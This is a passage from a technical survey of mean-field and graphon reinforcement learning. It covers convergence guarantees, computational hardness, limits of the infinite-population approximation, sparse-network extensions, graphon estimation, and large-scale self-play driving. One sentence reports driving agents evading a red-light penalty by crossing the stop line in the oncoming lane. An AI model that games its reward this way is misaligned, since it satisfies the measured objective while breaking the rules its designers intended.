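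Both methods have convergence proofs for monotone games, which in the mean-field setting are games where crowding makes a choice less attractive. For any two mean fields μ and μ′, the rewards must satisfy

Σ (μ(x) − μ′(x)) · (r(x, μ) − r(x, μ′)) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all states x. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, list the conditions behind the published proofs for games of fixed length. The rewards must be monotone, and the population must not affect how an agent's state changes. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time in an idealised version of the algorithm that learns continuously.

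The epidemic game satisfies the inequality trivially, since its rewards do not depend on other agents, but it fails the second condition because infection spreads through the transitions. Neither proof therefore applies, even though precautions do become less attractive as more agents take them.

The investment game fits better, because other firms affect only a firm's profit. On an Erdős–Rényi graphon the left-hand side of the inequality reduces to

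0.3 · (m − m′) · (1/(1 + pm) − 1/(1 + pm′))

where m and m′ are the average product qualities in the two populations. This is never positive, so the game is monotone. Yet this is the one graphon on which the plain loop needed a positive temperature. Monotonicity ensures that incentives push the population back towards equilibrium, but agents that jump to the best response can still overshoot.

### A version of PPO for graphon games

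Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*, combine smoothing, averaging and small steps in an algorithm called GMFG-PPO. Each agent's reward includes a bonus for randomness, weighted by the temperature. One iteration has four parts:

1. Estimate the mean field that the current policy produces, and the value of each action.
2. Mix this mean field into a running average with a small weight.
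3. Take one mirror-descent step towards better actions.
4. Mix in a little of the uniform policy, so that agents keep trying every action.

GMFG-PPO resembles PPO in that each update improves the policy while penalising large changes. Cui and Koeppl's loop solves the agent's whole problem before it changes the mean field, whereas GMFG-PPO takes a single policy step. It changes the mean field very slowly so that the policy has time to adapt. In a run of T iterations, the mixing weight is proportional to T^(−2/3), which for 1,000 iterations is about 0.01 times a constant.

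Zhang and colleagues prove that the policies and mean fields, averaged over a run of T iterations, approach the equilibrium of the regularised game with an error proportional to T^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as many iterations. An earlier algorithm for games without a network had a rate of T^(−1/5), so it needs about 100,000 times as many iterations for the same improvement.

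The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, and that the best response to any mean field visits the states that matter at equilibrium often enough. The estimates in the first part must also be accurate, since their errors carry over into the result. The most restrictive assumption is that the exact loop is a contraction, with a product of constants below 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds when the temperature is high enough. Their theorem shows that PPO-like updates, which take less compute, can replace a full solution in every round, but it still relies on strong smoothing to make the loop stable.

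### How hard the problem is without such assumptions

Yardim and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm could work without contraction and monotonicity. They proved that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete if rewards and transitions are only known to be Lipschitz. Problems in PPAD always have a solution because following a path through a large graph must lead to one, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with many players. No known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

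For games of fixed length, the result holds even if the population affects only the rewards, and only linearly. It also extends to graphon games, since a graphon equal to 1 everywhere gives an ordinary mean-field game. Cui and Koeppl's proof that an equilibrium exists therefore does not imply that anyone can compute it efficiently.

This is consistent with the convergence proof for softmax policies. At a high temperature, the loop needs only about log(1/ε) rounds to come within ε of the solution of a smoothed game, not the original one. If the loop also converged quickly at every temperature low enough to approximate the original game well, it would solve PPAD-complete problems efficiently. So in the hardest games, a temperature that stabilises the loop will probably leave agents a lot to gain by deviating. These are worst cases, and the epidemic game, with two states and two actions, may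 be much easier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs cover more kinds of game, but most still need smoothing or some special structure. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, study never-ending games in which agents maximise their average reward per step. They prove that the loop is a contraction under two conditions: the temperature must exceed a threshold that they calculate, and an agent's next state must not depend too strongly on its current state, its action or the population. For the second condition, they require a constant that measures this dependence to be smaller than the part of the next-state probabilities that is the same in all circumstances.

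In their example, users of a network choose between a reliable route that costs 0.5 and a cheap one that costs 0.2. The two constants are 0.20 and 0.68, and the temperature threshold is about 0.79. At a temperature of 2, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.71, and the loop converged in 20 rounds. When they estimated values and transitions from samples, the error levelled off at about 0.04 with 100 samples per estimate and about 0.004 with 10,000.

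However, the example is an easy test. Congestion lowers the reward and the chance of a good connection by the same amount on both routes, so it never changes which route is better. Without smoothing, the best response is always the cheap route, so the plain loop would also converge. At a temperature of 2, users take the expensive route about 47 percent of the time, and a user who always took the cheap route would gain about 0.1 per step.

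The epidemic game would fail Akbaş and colleagues' second condition at any temperature. A protected healthy agent is certain to be healthy at the next step, while an infected agent has only a 20 percent chance of being healthy. In the paper's units, the first constant is at least 1.6 and the second is 0.2. Akbaş and colleagues also note that in games of fixed length, the available theory requires more smoothing as the number of steps grows.

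Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, replace the separate rounds with a single long run that follows one agent. At every step, their algorithm updates the agent's policy, its critic and an estimate of the population's distribution. The ratio between two learning rates determines which problem the algorithm solves. If the population estimate changes slowly compared with the critic, the agent learns against a nearly fixed population, and the algorithm approaches the equilibrium of the mean-field game. If the estimate changes faster, it tracks the agent's own policy, and the algorithm approaches the planner's optimum.

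They prove convergence for continuous states and actions, which Cui and Koeppl's index classes cannot handle. The proof covers games that never end, and it requires every policy considered to lead to a stable long-run distribution of states. It does not cover the epidemic game, which ends after 50 steps and whose best policy depends on the time step. Their experiments cover only linear-quadratic problems in one and two dimensions, where explicit formulas give the right answer. Akbaş and colleagues describe another actor-critic method, by Zeng and colleagues, that also learns from a single run and needs no smoothing. Its guarantee instead requires the game to meet a structural condition, which allows more than one equilibrium.

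Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, address a different problem: the mean field itself can be too large to learn from. Their example is a delivery network with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each pair. The population's distribution over these combinations has 400 entries, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 links. They train a neural network on recorded data to find a short summary of the distribution, like the traffic on those links. With 200,000 records, each including a sample of 1,024 agents, the learned summary led to policies with lower exploitability than all 400 entries did.

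Makkar and colleagues also prove a bound on exploitability that shrinks with the square root of the number of records and the square root of the number of agents sampled in each. The bound assumes that the true model is on a finite list of candidates, and that the data is informative about some policy close to equilibrium and a good response to it. It does not show whether a loop converges, because the algorithm it covers compares all possible policies instead of iterating. They acknowledge that this is computationally intractable, so in the experiments they tested only the learned summary and found policies with standard methods such as mirror descent. Those methods came within about 0.00001 of equilibrium when given the true rewards, as expected, because travel times rise with traffic, which makes the game monotone.

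### What the infinite population contributes

The infinite population makes each best response a single-agent problem and removes random variation from the mean field. The epidemic loop had both advantages but still needed softmax policies to converge. Where mean-field methods do converge, it is because agents respond smoothly or slowly to the population, or because the game itself keeps their best responses from cycling.

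A finite population can also use softmax policies, average over past play or take smaller steps. Cui and Koeppl did not try a finite population of learners with as much smoothing as their graphon method needed, so their results do not show that the infinite limit made the difference on the epidemic game.

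## When does the graphon model misdescribe the real population?

A mean-field method that converges has solved a game with infinitely many agents, and its solution is useful for a real population only if that population's game is similar. For graphon methods, this means that the population must be large, the network must be dense, and no agent can have much influence on any other. Whoever computes the solution must also know the graphon and each agent's position in it. Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game is built to meet all of these conditions, except perhaps population size, but many real networks fail at least one.

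### How many agents are enough?

Yardim and colleagues work out the factor in front of 1/√N in the usual bound on what an agent can gain by deviating, for games in which every pair of agents interacts equally. If a game lasts H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent that deviates from the mean-field solution can gain at most a constant times

H² · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

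Here L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two population distributions when all policies stay the same. The sum reflects accumulated error, since a finite population's distribution differs from the predicted one by about 1/√N at each step, and every later step can multiply that error by up to L.

If L is at most 1, as in the investment game and others where other agents affect only the rewards, the bound grows no faster than H³. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the game. In the simplified epidemic game with a density of 0.5, L is 1.2, because a small outbreak grows by 20 percent per step when nobody takes precautions. Over 50 steps, the factor in front of 1/√N reaches about 110 million, so the bound is uninformative for populations smaller than about 10¹⁶.

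The actual errors in that game are much smaller. Near the equilibrium prevalence of one sixth, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.96, so chance fluctuations fade slowly instead of growing. By a rough calculation, prevalence would typically vary by nine percentage points in a population of 100 and by one point in a population of 10,000. The infection would also eventually die out by chance, which cannot happen in the infinite model.

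Some games behave as badly as the bound allows. Yardim and colleagues construct one with six states and two actions, in which each agent starts in one of two camps at random. Agents can change camps every two steps, and each time the larger camp's excess over half the population grows fivefold. Once a camp has more than 60 percent of the agents, everyone joins it. Between these changes, each agent picks one of the two actions, and the only mean-field equilibrium is to pick the two equally often.

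With infinitely many agents, the two camps stay equal. With 10,000 agents, chance typically puts one camp half a percentage point above an even split. That lead grows to 2.5 points, then 12.5, and after about six steps everyone is in the same camp. With a million agents, this would take about ten steps. Under these rewards, agents who keep following the mean-field policy after that lose a roughly constant amount per step compared with what they could earn. To prevent this over a horizon of H steps, the population would have to grow in proportion to 2^H, which is about 10¹⁵ when H is 50.

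The approximation is poor in this game even though no agent has much influence on any other, so weak individual influence does not guarantee a good one. The proof suggests that when the finite game is long, agents would gain little per step by deviating from a different fixed policy, but an algorithm that solves the infinite game would not find that policy.

The approximation can be worse in games that never end. Yardim and colleagues prove that if the population's dynamics can amplify differences, an agent's possible gain from deviating may shrink no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the exponent is about −0.0145, so a millionfold increase in population would reduce the gain by less than a fifth.

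### Networks that are too sparse for a graphon

In a W-random graph, the average number of neighbours grows in proportion to the population, but the number of contacts people have does not. If people have five contacts on average, about 1 percent of all possible links exist in a population of 500, but only 0.0005 percent in a population of a million. As the population grows, this share falls to zero, so the limit is W = 0 whatever the pattern of contacts.

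Agents do not interact in that limit. This is right for a game in which each link has a weight of 1/N, because five neighbours in a population of a million have almost no effect. But it is wrong if an agent's risk depends on the share of its own neighbours who are infected. Each of five neighbours then accounts for a fifth of the risk, so individual influence is no longer weak.

Two extensions of graphons cover moderately sparse networks. In an Lp graphon, W describes relative densities, and the probability of a link is W(x, y) times a factor that shrinks as the population grows. This preserves the pattern of connections even though the density goes to zero. W can exceed 1 or even be unbounded, which allows for some very well-connected agents. A graphex instead lets positions run from zero to infinity, and has separate terms for isolated links and for stars, in which many agents have a link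 only to the same hub.

Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, point out that mean-field methods based on either extension still need the average number of neighbours to grow without limit as the population grows. It could grow like √N, for example, which gives 100 neighbours in a population of 10,000 and 1,000 in a population of a million. This excludes networks whose average stays finite, including power-law networks with an exponent above two. In a power-law network, the share of agents with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−γ), where γ now stands for the exponent. Fabian and colleagues cite the internet, scientific co-author networks and some biological networks as at least roughly following such laws, with exponents between two and three.

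### Many small neighbourhoods and a few hubs

At an exponent of 2.5, three quarters of agents have only one neighbour, and the average number of neighbours is just under two. About 96 percent of agents have at most five neighbours, but Fabian and colleagues calculate that they account for less than 68 percent of that average. Ignoring the remaining agents, the hubs, would therefore discard about a third of the connections. Treating everyone like a hub would be just as inaccurate, because an agent's only neighbour is either infected or not, so the agent never faces an "average" neighbourhood.

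Their model, local weak mean-field control, uses a different kind of limit. A sequence of networks converges in the local weak sense if, as the networks grow, the probability of each possible set of surroundings for a randomly chosen agent, out to any fixed number of links, approaches a fixed value. A growing ring converges in this sense because every agent always has two neighbours, though its graphon limit is zero. Fabian and colleagues prove that when networks converge this way, the share of agents in each state among those with k neighbours converges to a predictable value.

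Computing this value exactly is impractical because an agent's state after t steps can depend on everyone within t links, and the number of possible surroundings grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. Fabian and colleagues therefore use a "two-systems approximation". They choose a threshold k* and track a separate mean field for each number of neighbours up to k*, and a single one for all agents with more than k* neighbours.

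They then estimate the state of a typical neighbour. A hub appears in many agents' neighbourhoods, so they weight agents by their number of neighbours:

G = Σ k · P(k) · μ_k / Σ k · P(k)

where P(k) is the share of agents with k neighbours and μ_k is the distribution of their states. At an exponent of 2.5, only 4 percent of agents have more than five neighbours, but about 33 percent of neighbours do. The approximation assumes that every agent above the threshold sees exactly the mix G. An agent with k neighbours below the threshold sees k independent draws from it. Suppose G says that 20 percent of neighbours are infected. An agent with two neighbours then has no infected neighbour with probability 0.64, one with probability 0.32 and two with probability 0.04.

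The approximation redraws each agent's neighbours at every step, whereas real neighbours stay the same. If two agents are linked only to each other and both have recovered, neither can catch the infection again, but the approximation still exposes them to an average neighbour. A more detailed version tracks how neighbours' states change from one step to the next, but it requires much more computation.

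Fabian and colleagues compared the predictions with simulations on eight real networks of about 14,000 to 3.2 million nodes, including email, internet and social networks. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and simulated distributions of states, in percentage points, from the best network to the worst.

| Problem | Lp graphon | Graphex | Two-systems approximation | More detailed version |
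|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS epidemic | 10.1–28.2 | 3.8–10.9 | 1.6–5.0 | 0.9–4.2 |
| Epidemic with lasting immunity | 4.9–10.0 | 1.0–4.6 | 0.6–2.6 | 0.3–2.6 |
| Choosing colours unlike the neighbours' | 34.2–39.8 | 4.9–32.6 | 0.2–1.1 | Too slow to compute |
| Spreading a rumour | 9.7–22.6 | 2.7–9.0 | 1.7–5.0 | Too slow to compute |

The two-systems approximation was more accurate than both earlier models on every network and every problem. Its advantage over the graphex was sometimes small, as in the SIS epidemic on the Enron email network, where its error was 3.4 points and the graphex's was 4.7.

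Fabian and colleagues train a single planner with PPO to find good policies. At each step, the planner takes the mean fields as input and sets the action probabilities for agents with each number of neighbours. It can train either on the approximate equations or directly on a network, where the agents follow its policy and do not learn. Fabian and colleagues compared the planner with IPPO on synthetic networks of 167, 406, 860 and 1,598 agents, giving each method 24 hours on 96 processors. The planner trained on the network did better than IPPO in all 16 combinations of problem and network. In the SIS epidemic, its best score was between −9.1 and −12.5, compared with −19.7 to −22.4 for IPPO.

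This large gap doesn't isolate the effect of non-stationarity, because the planner also sees the state of the whole population, which independent learners normally don't, and has far fewer decisions to learn. The problems are also cooperative, so the results are weak evidence about whether selfish agents would reach an equilibrium.

The planner trained on the equations is harder to judge because Fabian and colleagues scored it within the approximate model. On the rumour problem with 1,598 agents, it scored 1.33, while the planner trained on the actual network scored 0.17. With 860 agents the scores were close, at 1.47 and 1.35, so the larger gap seems more likely to come from poor training on the other networks than from an overly optimistic model.

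### What the number of neighbours leaves out

Two agents with the same number of neighbours can be in very different situations. Schmidt and Cui therefore replace the mean field with the distribution of whole neighbourhoods, including who is linked to whom and each agent's state.

They prove that a planner needs only part of this. Influence travels at most one link per step, so with T − t steps left, the best policy depends only on what lies within T − t links of an agent. Two steps before the end, an agent three links away can no longer matter. The planner can therefore work backwards from the end, as in an ordinary control problem, using neighbourhoods that grow by one link for each earlier step.

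The result also gives a theoretical reason to use graph neural networks, since k rounds of message passing summarise what lies within k links of each agent. Averaging these summaries over all agents describes the distribution of neighbourhoods, the input that both the planner (the actor) and its critic need. Schmidt and Cui also show that a few rounds can be enough in a long game. If no single neighbour has too much effect, the loss from using only information within k links shrinks exponentially with k. But the rate depends on the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so the guarantee is least useful for networks with big hubs.

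The theory was tested on two epidemic problems designed to make the planner of Fabian and colleagues fail. One is set on a square grid, where nearly all agents have the same number of neighbours. The planner used only that number and the overall infection level, so it vaccinated everyone. Agents that could see their neighbours' health vaccinated more selectively and had a lower loss.

The other has 20 separate triangles of three agents each. Five agents start out infected, either concentrated in a few triangles or scattered over many, and there is a penalty if too many triangles end up with several infected agents. It is best to contain scattered infections and leave concentrated ones alone. The older planner has to treat the two cases alike because every agent has two neighbours and the total number of infections is the same in both, but the graph neural network learned to tell them apart.

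These tests are small and purpose-built, and Schmidt and Cui describe the older method as already very effective in many settings. Standard graph neural networks cannot distinguish a ring of six agents from two triangles when all agents are in the same state, because every agent has two neighbours in both. The theory covers only cooperative problems, and Schmidt and Cui leave its extension to selfish agents for future work.

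### When nobody knows the graphon

Even a perfect solver produces a poor policy if it starts from the wrong graphon. Suppose a planner believes that an Erdős–Rényi network has a density of 0.5 when it is 0.75. In the simplified epidemic game, agents would take precautions 40 percent of the time instead of 62.5 percent. Prevalence would settle at 44 percent rather than 11 percent, and each agent would lose about 1 per step when it could lose only 0.5 by always protecting itself. The computed exploitability would still be zero, because the algorithm measures it in the game with the assumed density.

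Getting an agent's position wrong can also increase its losses. Suppose a fifth of agents at every index are infected under uniform attachment. An agent at index 0.9 loses about 0.14 per step in the long run if it never takes precautions. If it follows the policy for a well-connected agent and always protects itself, it loses 0.5 per step.

Estimating the graphon is a different problem from solving the game. It is a statistical question about which graphon best explains some data, and more training against the wrong graphon does nothing to answer it. Most earlier methods estimate a graphon from an observed network. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the links are hidden and that a central learner sees only the states, actions and rewards of N sampled agents over L episodes. Their method has three steps:

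1. Take a candidate graphon and estimate the influence on each sampled agent by averaging the other sampled agents' states, weighted by the candidate's link densities.
2. Use this estimate, along with the agent's own state and action, to predict its next state and reward.
3. Choose the graphon and the prediction rules that together give the smallest squared error.

In the epidemic game, agents with low indices would be infected more often than the others, and a constant graphon would fail to predict this. Even so, the data may not determine the graphon uniquely. For example, a density of 0.5 with an infection rate of 0.8 produces the same risks as a density of 1 with a rate of 0.4. This ambiguity does not affect predictions of the game, and the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues cover prediction errors, not the distance between the estimated graphon and the true one.

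The method needs each agent's position to compute the weights in the first step. If the positions are unknown, the learner must also infer them, and N agents have N! possible orderings, which is about 3.6 million for ten agents and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty. Only the relative positions matter, since relabelling the agents and rearranging the graphon to match leaves the game unchanged. But the learner still has to search the orderings. Zhang and colleagues analyse how much data this takes but don't offer a fast way to do it.

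The data requirements differ greatly. The table shows how much more data is enough, according to the bounds, to halve the error in the learned equilibrium.

| What the learner knows | Sampled agents | Episodes per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, evenly spaced | 16 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Positions, randomly spaced | 256 times as many | No increase needed |
| Only that positions are evenly spaced | 16 times as many | 4,096 times as many |

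In each case the algorithm also needs about eight times as many iterations. The last row still requires some knowledge of positions, because every agent in the population must know which sampled agent is closest to it. Zhang and colleagues do not analyse the case where positions are both random and unknown, which occurs in W-random graphs when nobody records the indices.

In simulations of the epidemic and investment games that sampled as few as seven agents, learning the graphon reportedly reduced exploitability. This suggests that the method can work with much less data than the bounds imply, at least on simple graphons.

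### Sampling a few neighbours

Even a known graphon can take a lot of computation to use if agents respond to the current states of those around them. Each of n agents then has to average over the other n − 1 at every step, which takes about a trillion operations for a million agents. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full average with a random sample of κ neighbours. Each agent samples others in proportion to the graphon's weights, so it is more likely to sample those with whom it interacts strongly.

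Like an opinion poll, the sample gives a more accurate estimate as it grows. If one sixth of an agent's neighbourhood is infected, a sample of eight neighbours estimates that share with a standard error of 13 percentage points, and a sample of 100 reduces the error to about four points. Training also takes less computation, because the algorithm learns action values for a small system of one agent and κ neighbours. All n agents then use the resulting policy.

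Anand and colleagues prove that the gap between the team's expected return and the optimum shrinks like 1/√κ, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of training samples grows polynomially with κ and does not depend on n if κ is fixed. They suggest letting κ grow like log n. Training then needs very few samples, but the gap shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. For a million agents, log n is about 14 and 1/√14 is about 0.27.

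They tested the method on 25 simulated warehouse robots arranged in a five-by-five grid, where robots get in each other's way if too many nearby ones are working. The average return was close to its best value from about κ = 8 and changed little up to κ = 24, which they treat as the solution without sampling. The formal guarantee doesn't explain this success, because with the rewards and discount rate used in the test, the bound is larger than the highest possible return unless each robot samples about 60,000 neighbours.

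The test is also too small to show much of a saving. On an evenly spaced grid of this size, each robot has at most eight others within the interaction radius of 0.3, so it could have looked at all of them. A test with thousands of agents, each with hundreds of neighbours, would be more informative.

The method needs the graphon's weights and a simulator that can start from any chosen situation, and its guarantee covers only cooperative agents. Every agent must also have someone to sample, which rules out the agent at index 1 under uniform attachment. Because an agent samples in proportion to the weights, it learns what share of its neighbourhood is infected but not how large that neighbourhood is. To work out its risk in the epidemic game, it would have to multiply this share by its expected number of links divided by N. Cui and Koeppl's method would gain little from sampling, since it averages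 over only 101 index classes and its agents never observe their neighbours.

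## When does ordinary multi-agent learning succeed with many agents?

Ordinary multi-agent learning has a better record than MAPPO's single failure on the epidemic game suggests. A form of independent PPO has learned to control up to 150 simulated road users in one scene. But MAPPO has also failed with eight agents on a task with no random network and no conflict of interest, so the number of agents alone is a poor predictor of whether learning will succeed.

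### The benchmarks of 2020 to 2022

IPPO and MAPPO are well regarded because of their results on small teams. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2021) found that the two methods could match more elaborate ones in cooperative StarCraft battles. Most teams in those battles have ten or fewer agents, the largest has 27, and all agents on a team share the same goal.

Lee and colleagues tried a wider range of games, with two to four agents and default settings. In one cooperative game, each of two agents has a landmark to reach, but only its partner knows which one. Most independent learners scored lower than the multi-agent methods, but one that remembered earlier observations caught up, even though both agents were still learning at once. Missing information therefore seems to explain much of the gap. In a chase game, three predators share a reward and a faster prey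 loses whatever a predator gains. Independent learners performed well individually but did not learn to cooperate with allies or compete with opponents, so mixed interests can apparently cause problems even with only four agents.

### Self-play with up to 150 road users

The clearest large-scale success is in simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play, in which copies of one learning policy control all the agents in a scene. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts between 1 and 150 road users on a map and gives each its own destination. Each agent is rewarded for reaching its goals and penalized for collisions, leaving the road or running red lights. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random between agents, so cautious and reckless drivers share the road, and no agent can see another's goals or weights.

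This is essentially IPPO with parameter sharing, because each agent's critic receives only the observations its policy receives and predicts that agent's own return. Training covered a trillion agent steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving, and took just under ten days on eight GPUs. After a billion steps, the cars could drive forward and avoid collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, they reliably got through a bottleneck where several lanes became one. They needed the full trillion to handle a junction where three streams of traffic merge. *CaRL* (2025), another driving paper, calls this recipe "remarkably inefficient" because it needs so many samples.

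The finished policy was trained without human driving data or the benchmarks used to test it. On CARLA, which has long urban routes, it averaged 94.7, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier method. It also scored higher on two benchmarks based on recorded traffic, with 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. In a separate test with 50 cars per scene, all set to drive cautiously, the cars averaged about 3 million km between incidents.

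Some of the PPO settings match those of the epidemic run, and others are very different.

| Setting | MAPPO on the epidemic game | Self-play driving |
|---|---|---|
| Clip parameter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GAE lambda | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Passes per batch | 30 | 3 |
| Samples per gradient step | 128 | 256,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0005, falling to zero |

A PPO clip of 0.2 worked with up to 150 agents, which is evidence against a strict rule that the clip must shrink as 1/N. The biggest difference from the epidemic run is the amount of data behind each gradient step. With 2,000 times as many samples, the gradient could be up to 45 times less noisy, though samples from the same scene are not fully independent. The number of gradient steps per batch may be about the same. By a rough calculation, one round of data collection yields about 330 million decisions,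 and PPO uses about a fifth of them. Three passes over that fifth take roughly 800 gradient steps, compared with about 940 in the epidemic run.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard samples with near-zero advantage, such as those from a car driving straight along an empty road, so PPO uses only a fifth of the data. Without this filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes. They also searched for good settings on a simplified version of the task, whereas Cui and Koeppl took theirs from a different problem. The driving result therefore shows what a carefully tuned form of independent PPO can do.

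It also shows that learning can succeed in a randomly drawn environment. The number of cars, their goals and the timing of traffic lights vary between episodes, and the maps come in 128 variants. But Gigaflow runs 38,400 scenes in parallel, so each batch averages over many draws.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not measure exploitability. The benchmarks place one copy of the policy among cars that follow simple rules, and the 3-million-km test places it among other copies of itself. Neither test shows whether a car could earn more reward by driving differently from the rest, for example by forcing its way into junctions because the others will brake. One could test this by freezing the policy for 49 cars and training the fiftieth against them. A stable final policy would not answer the question either, because the learning rate falls to zero and the policy stops changing whether or not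 a car could still do better.

### One learning car or eleven

*DriveZero* (2026) provides a rough test of whether simultaneous learning does any harm. It compares PPO training for one car with self-play in which the same policy also drives up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. In both versions, some of the other traffic replays recordings or follows a fixed rule. Four self-play variants averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six evaluations, which the paper describes as comparable to the single-car version. The self-play variants trained for twice as many updates, so they may have learned more slowly. Still, the policy learned to drive well with up to ten other learners on the road.

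Other attempts at self-play driving have done worse. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed a recipe similar to Gigaflow's, with 32 agents per scene and a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their two models scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's test routes, where the Gigaflow policy scored 93. The models were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

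Most of the faults that Sisask and colleagues identified have little to do with simultaneous learning. They inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84 percent to a difference in how CARLA and their own simulator define a violation. In the rest, the car had learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. The cars also had no incentive to stop at stop signs when nobody was coming. Of the two models, the one that was better at avoiding other vehicles had a collision record broadly similar to the Gigaflow policy's.

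One fault may come from training the driving policy only with copies of itself. When a car it controlled pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle that followed fixed rules, both sometimes braked and stayed where they were. In self-play, the oncoming vehicle might have made room.

Cars can also settle on a rule that makes them unsuitable for their intended use. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which two cars would collide unless one gave way, with a stop line in front of the car on the side road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the stop line changed what happened in only one encounter. As with the two drivers on the narrow road, several rules can work if everyone follows the same one, and nothing in the reward favoured the legal rule. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges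 from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions" that don't work with people.

It is unclear how far these results extend beyond driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains up to 64 agents per scene with a shared policy, notes that most earlier successes of self-play came from variants of zero-sum games. Driving is probably a general-sum game, where the players' gains and losses need not cancel. *Pictura* (2026) states that self-play yields robust driving only at scale. Its simulator supports over a thousand agents per environment, but this software limit is not evidence that so many agents can learn together.

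### Eight agents that miss their targets

Agents with a common goal can fail even in a small team. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed N agents on a grid with N targets to reach as quickly as possible. Ten percent of the time, a random move replaced the one an agent had chosen. The agents could not collide or block one another, so they interacted only because each target needed a different agent. The grid grew with the population to keep the density of targets roughly constant.

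With eight agents, MAPPO did not reach a 70 percent success rate within 2 billion agent steps, or about 6 million episodes. A method called SALT-PPO reached 99 percent with up to 128 agents. Where both methods reached a given success rate, SALT-PPO needed up to 480 times fewer steps.

MAPPO has to learn which agent should go to which target at the same time as it learns how to get there. SALT separates the two problems:

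1. At the start of each episode, give every agent a different target, usually by minimising the total estimated travel cost but sometimes at random.
2. Keep these targets fixed while all agents follow one shared policy, which takes an agent's position and its target as inputs.
3. Use all the journeys to improve the policy and the cost estimates, then start the next episode.

The theory behind this starts from j(s, z), the lowest expected cost for a single agent to get from position s to target z. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the team's lowest expected cost per agent, J, satisfies

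J ≤ min over σ of (1/N) Σ j(s_i, z_σ(i))

where σ ranges over every way of giving each agent a different target. The team may do better than this bound because agents can swap targets after one of them has been unlucky. If moves have no random element, the two sides are equal.

Once the targets are fixed, no agent can affect another's journey, so each faces a stationary problem. SALT therefore removes non-stationarity, but it also assigns targets with an exact algorithm and gives each agent its own goal. The comparison with MAPPO can't show which of these changes caused the difference in results.

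Pezzetti and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure to the number of joint states and actions, which grows exponentially with N. This can't be a complete explanation, because independent PPO handled a scene with 150 cars, which has far more joint states than a grid with eight agents. A more specific difficulty may be assigning agents to targets. Eight agents can divide eight targets among themselves in 40,320 ways, most of which involve long detours.

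MAPPO also used the settings from an earlier test with seven agents, including small neural networks with 64 hidden units. Its critic receives 6N + 1 numbers and its policy receives a list of all the targets, so both inputs grow with the population, while SALT's inputs stay the same size. Larger neural networks or better settings might let MAPPO handle more than eight agents. But the experiment shows that MAPPO can fail even when there is no random network and the agents don't compete.

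SALT does not solve the epidemic game, because the theory assumes that agents do not affect each other's movements, which rules out collisions and other strong interactions. Pezzetti and colleagues extend the theory to agents that depend weakly on the rest of the population. But on an Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5, an unprotected agent's risk of infection ranges from zero to 0.4 per step, depending on how many others are infected. The agents in the epidemic game also have no common objective.

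### Instability in open teams

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which only some members learn. The others follow policies trained beforehand with five different algorithms, and the mix changes between episodes. The paper reports unstable learning in "large-scale" StarCraft battles, but these involve teams of only eight and ten.

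The instability occurred in their own extension of IPPO and of POAM, a related method that also models its teammates. The extension replaces the team reward R with a separate reward for each agent i:

φ_i = R − Σ (V_j(s) − γV_j(s′))

The sum covers every other agent j, V_j is that agent's estimated value, and s and s′ are the current and next states. In a team of ten, the sum has nine terms, each with its own error. The total error is typically three times as large as a single error if the errors are independent, and nine times as large if they all have the same sign.

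Wang and colleagues suspect that this accumulation destabilised learning. Limiting how far the value estimates could move in each update steadied the POAM version but not the IPPO version. Ordinary IPPO held up better, since the extension did not improve on it in the ten-agent battle. The results therefore show how a method can become noisier with team size when it adds one estimated term per teammate, but not that open teams destabilise IPPO.

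### Mean-field methods and ordinary learners on the same task

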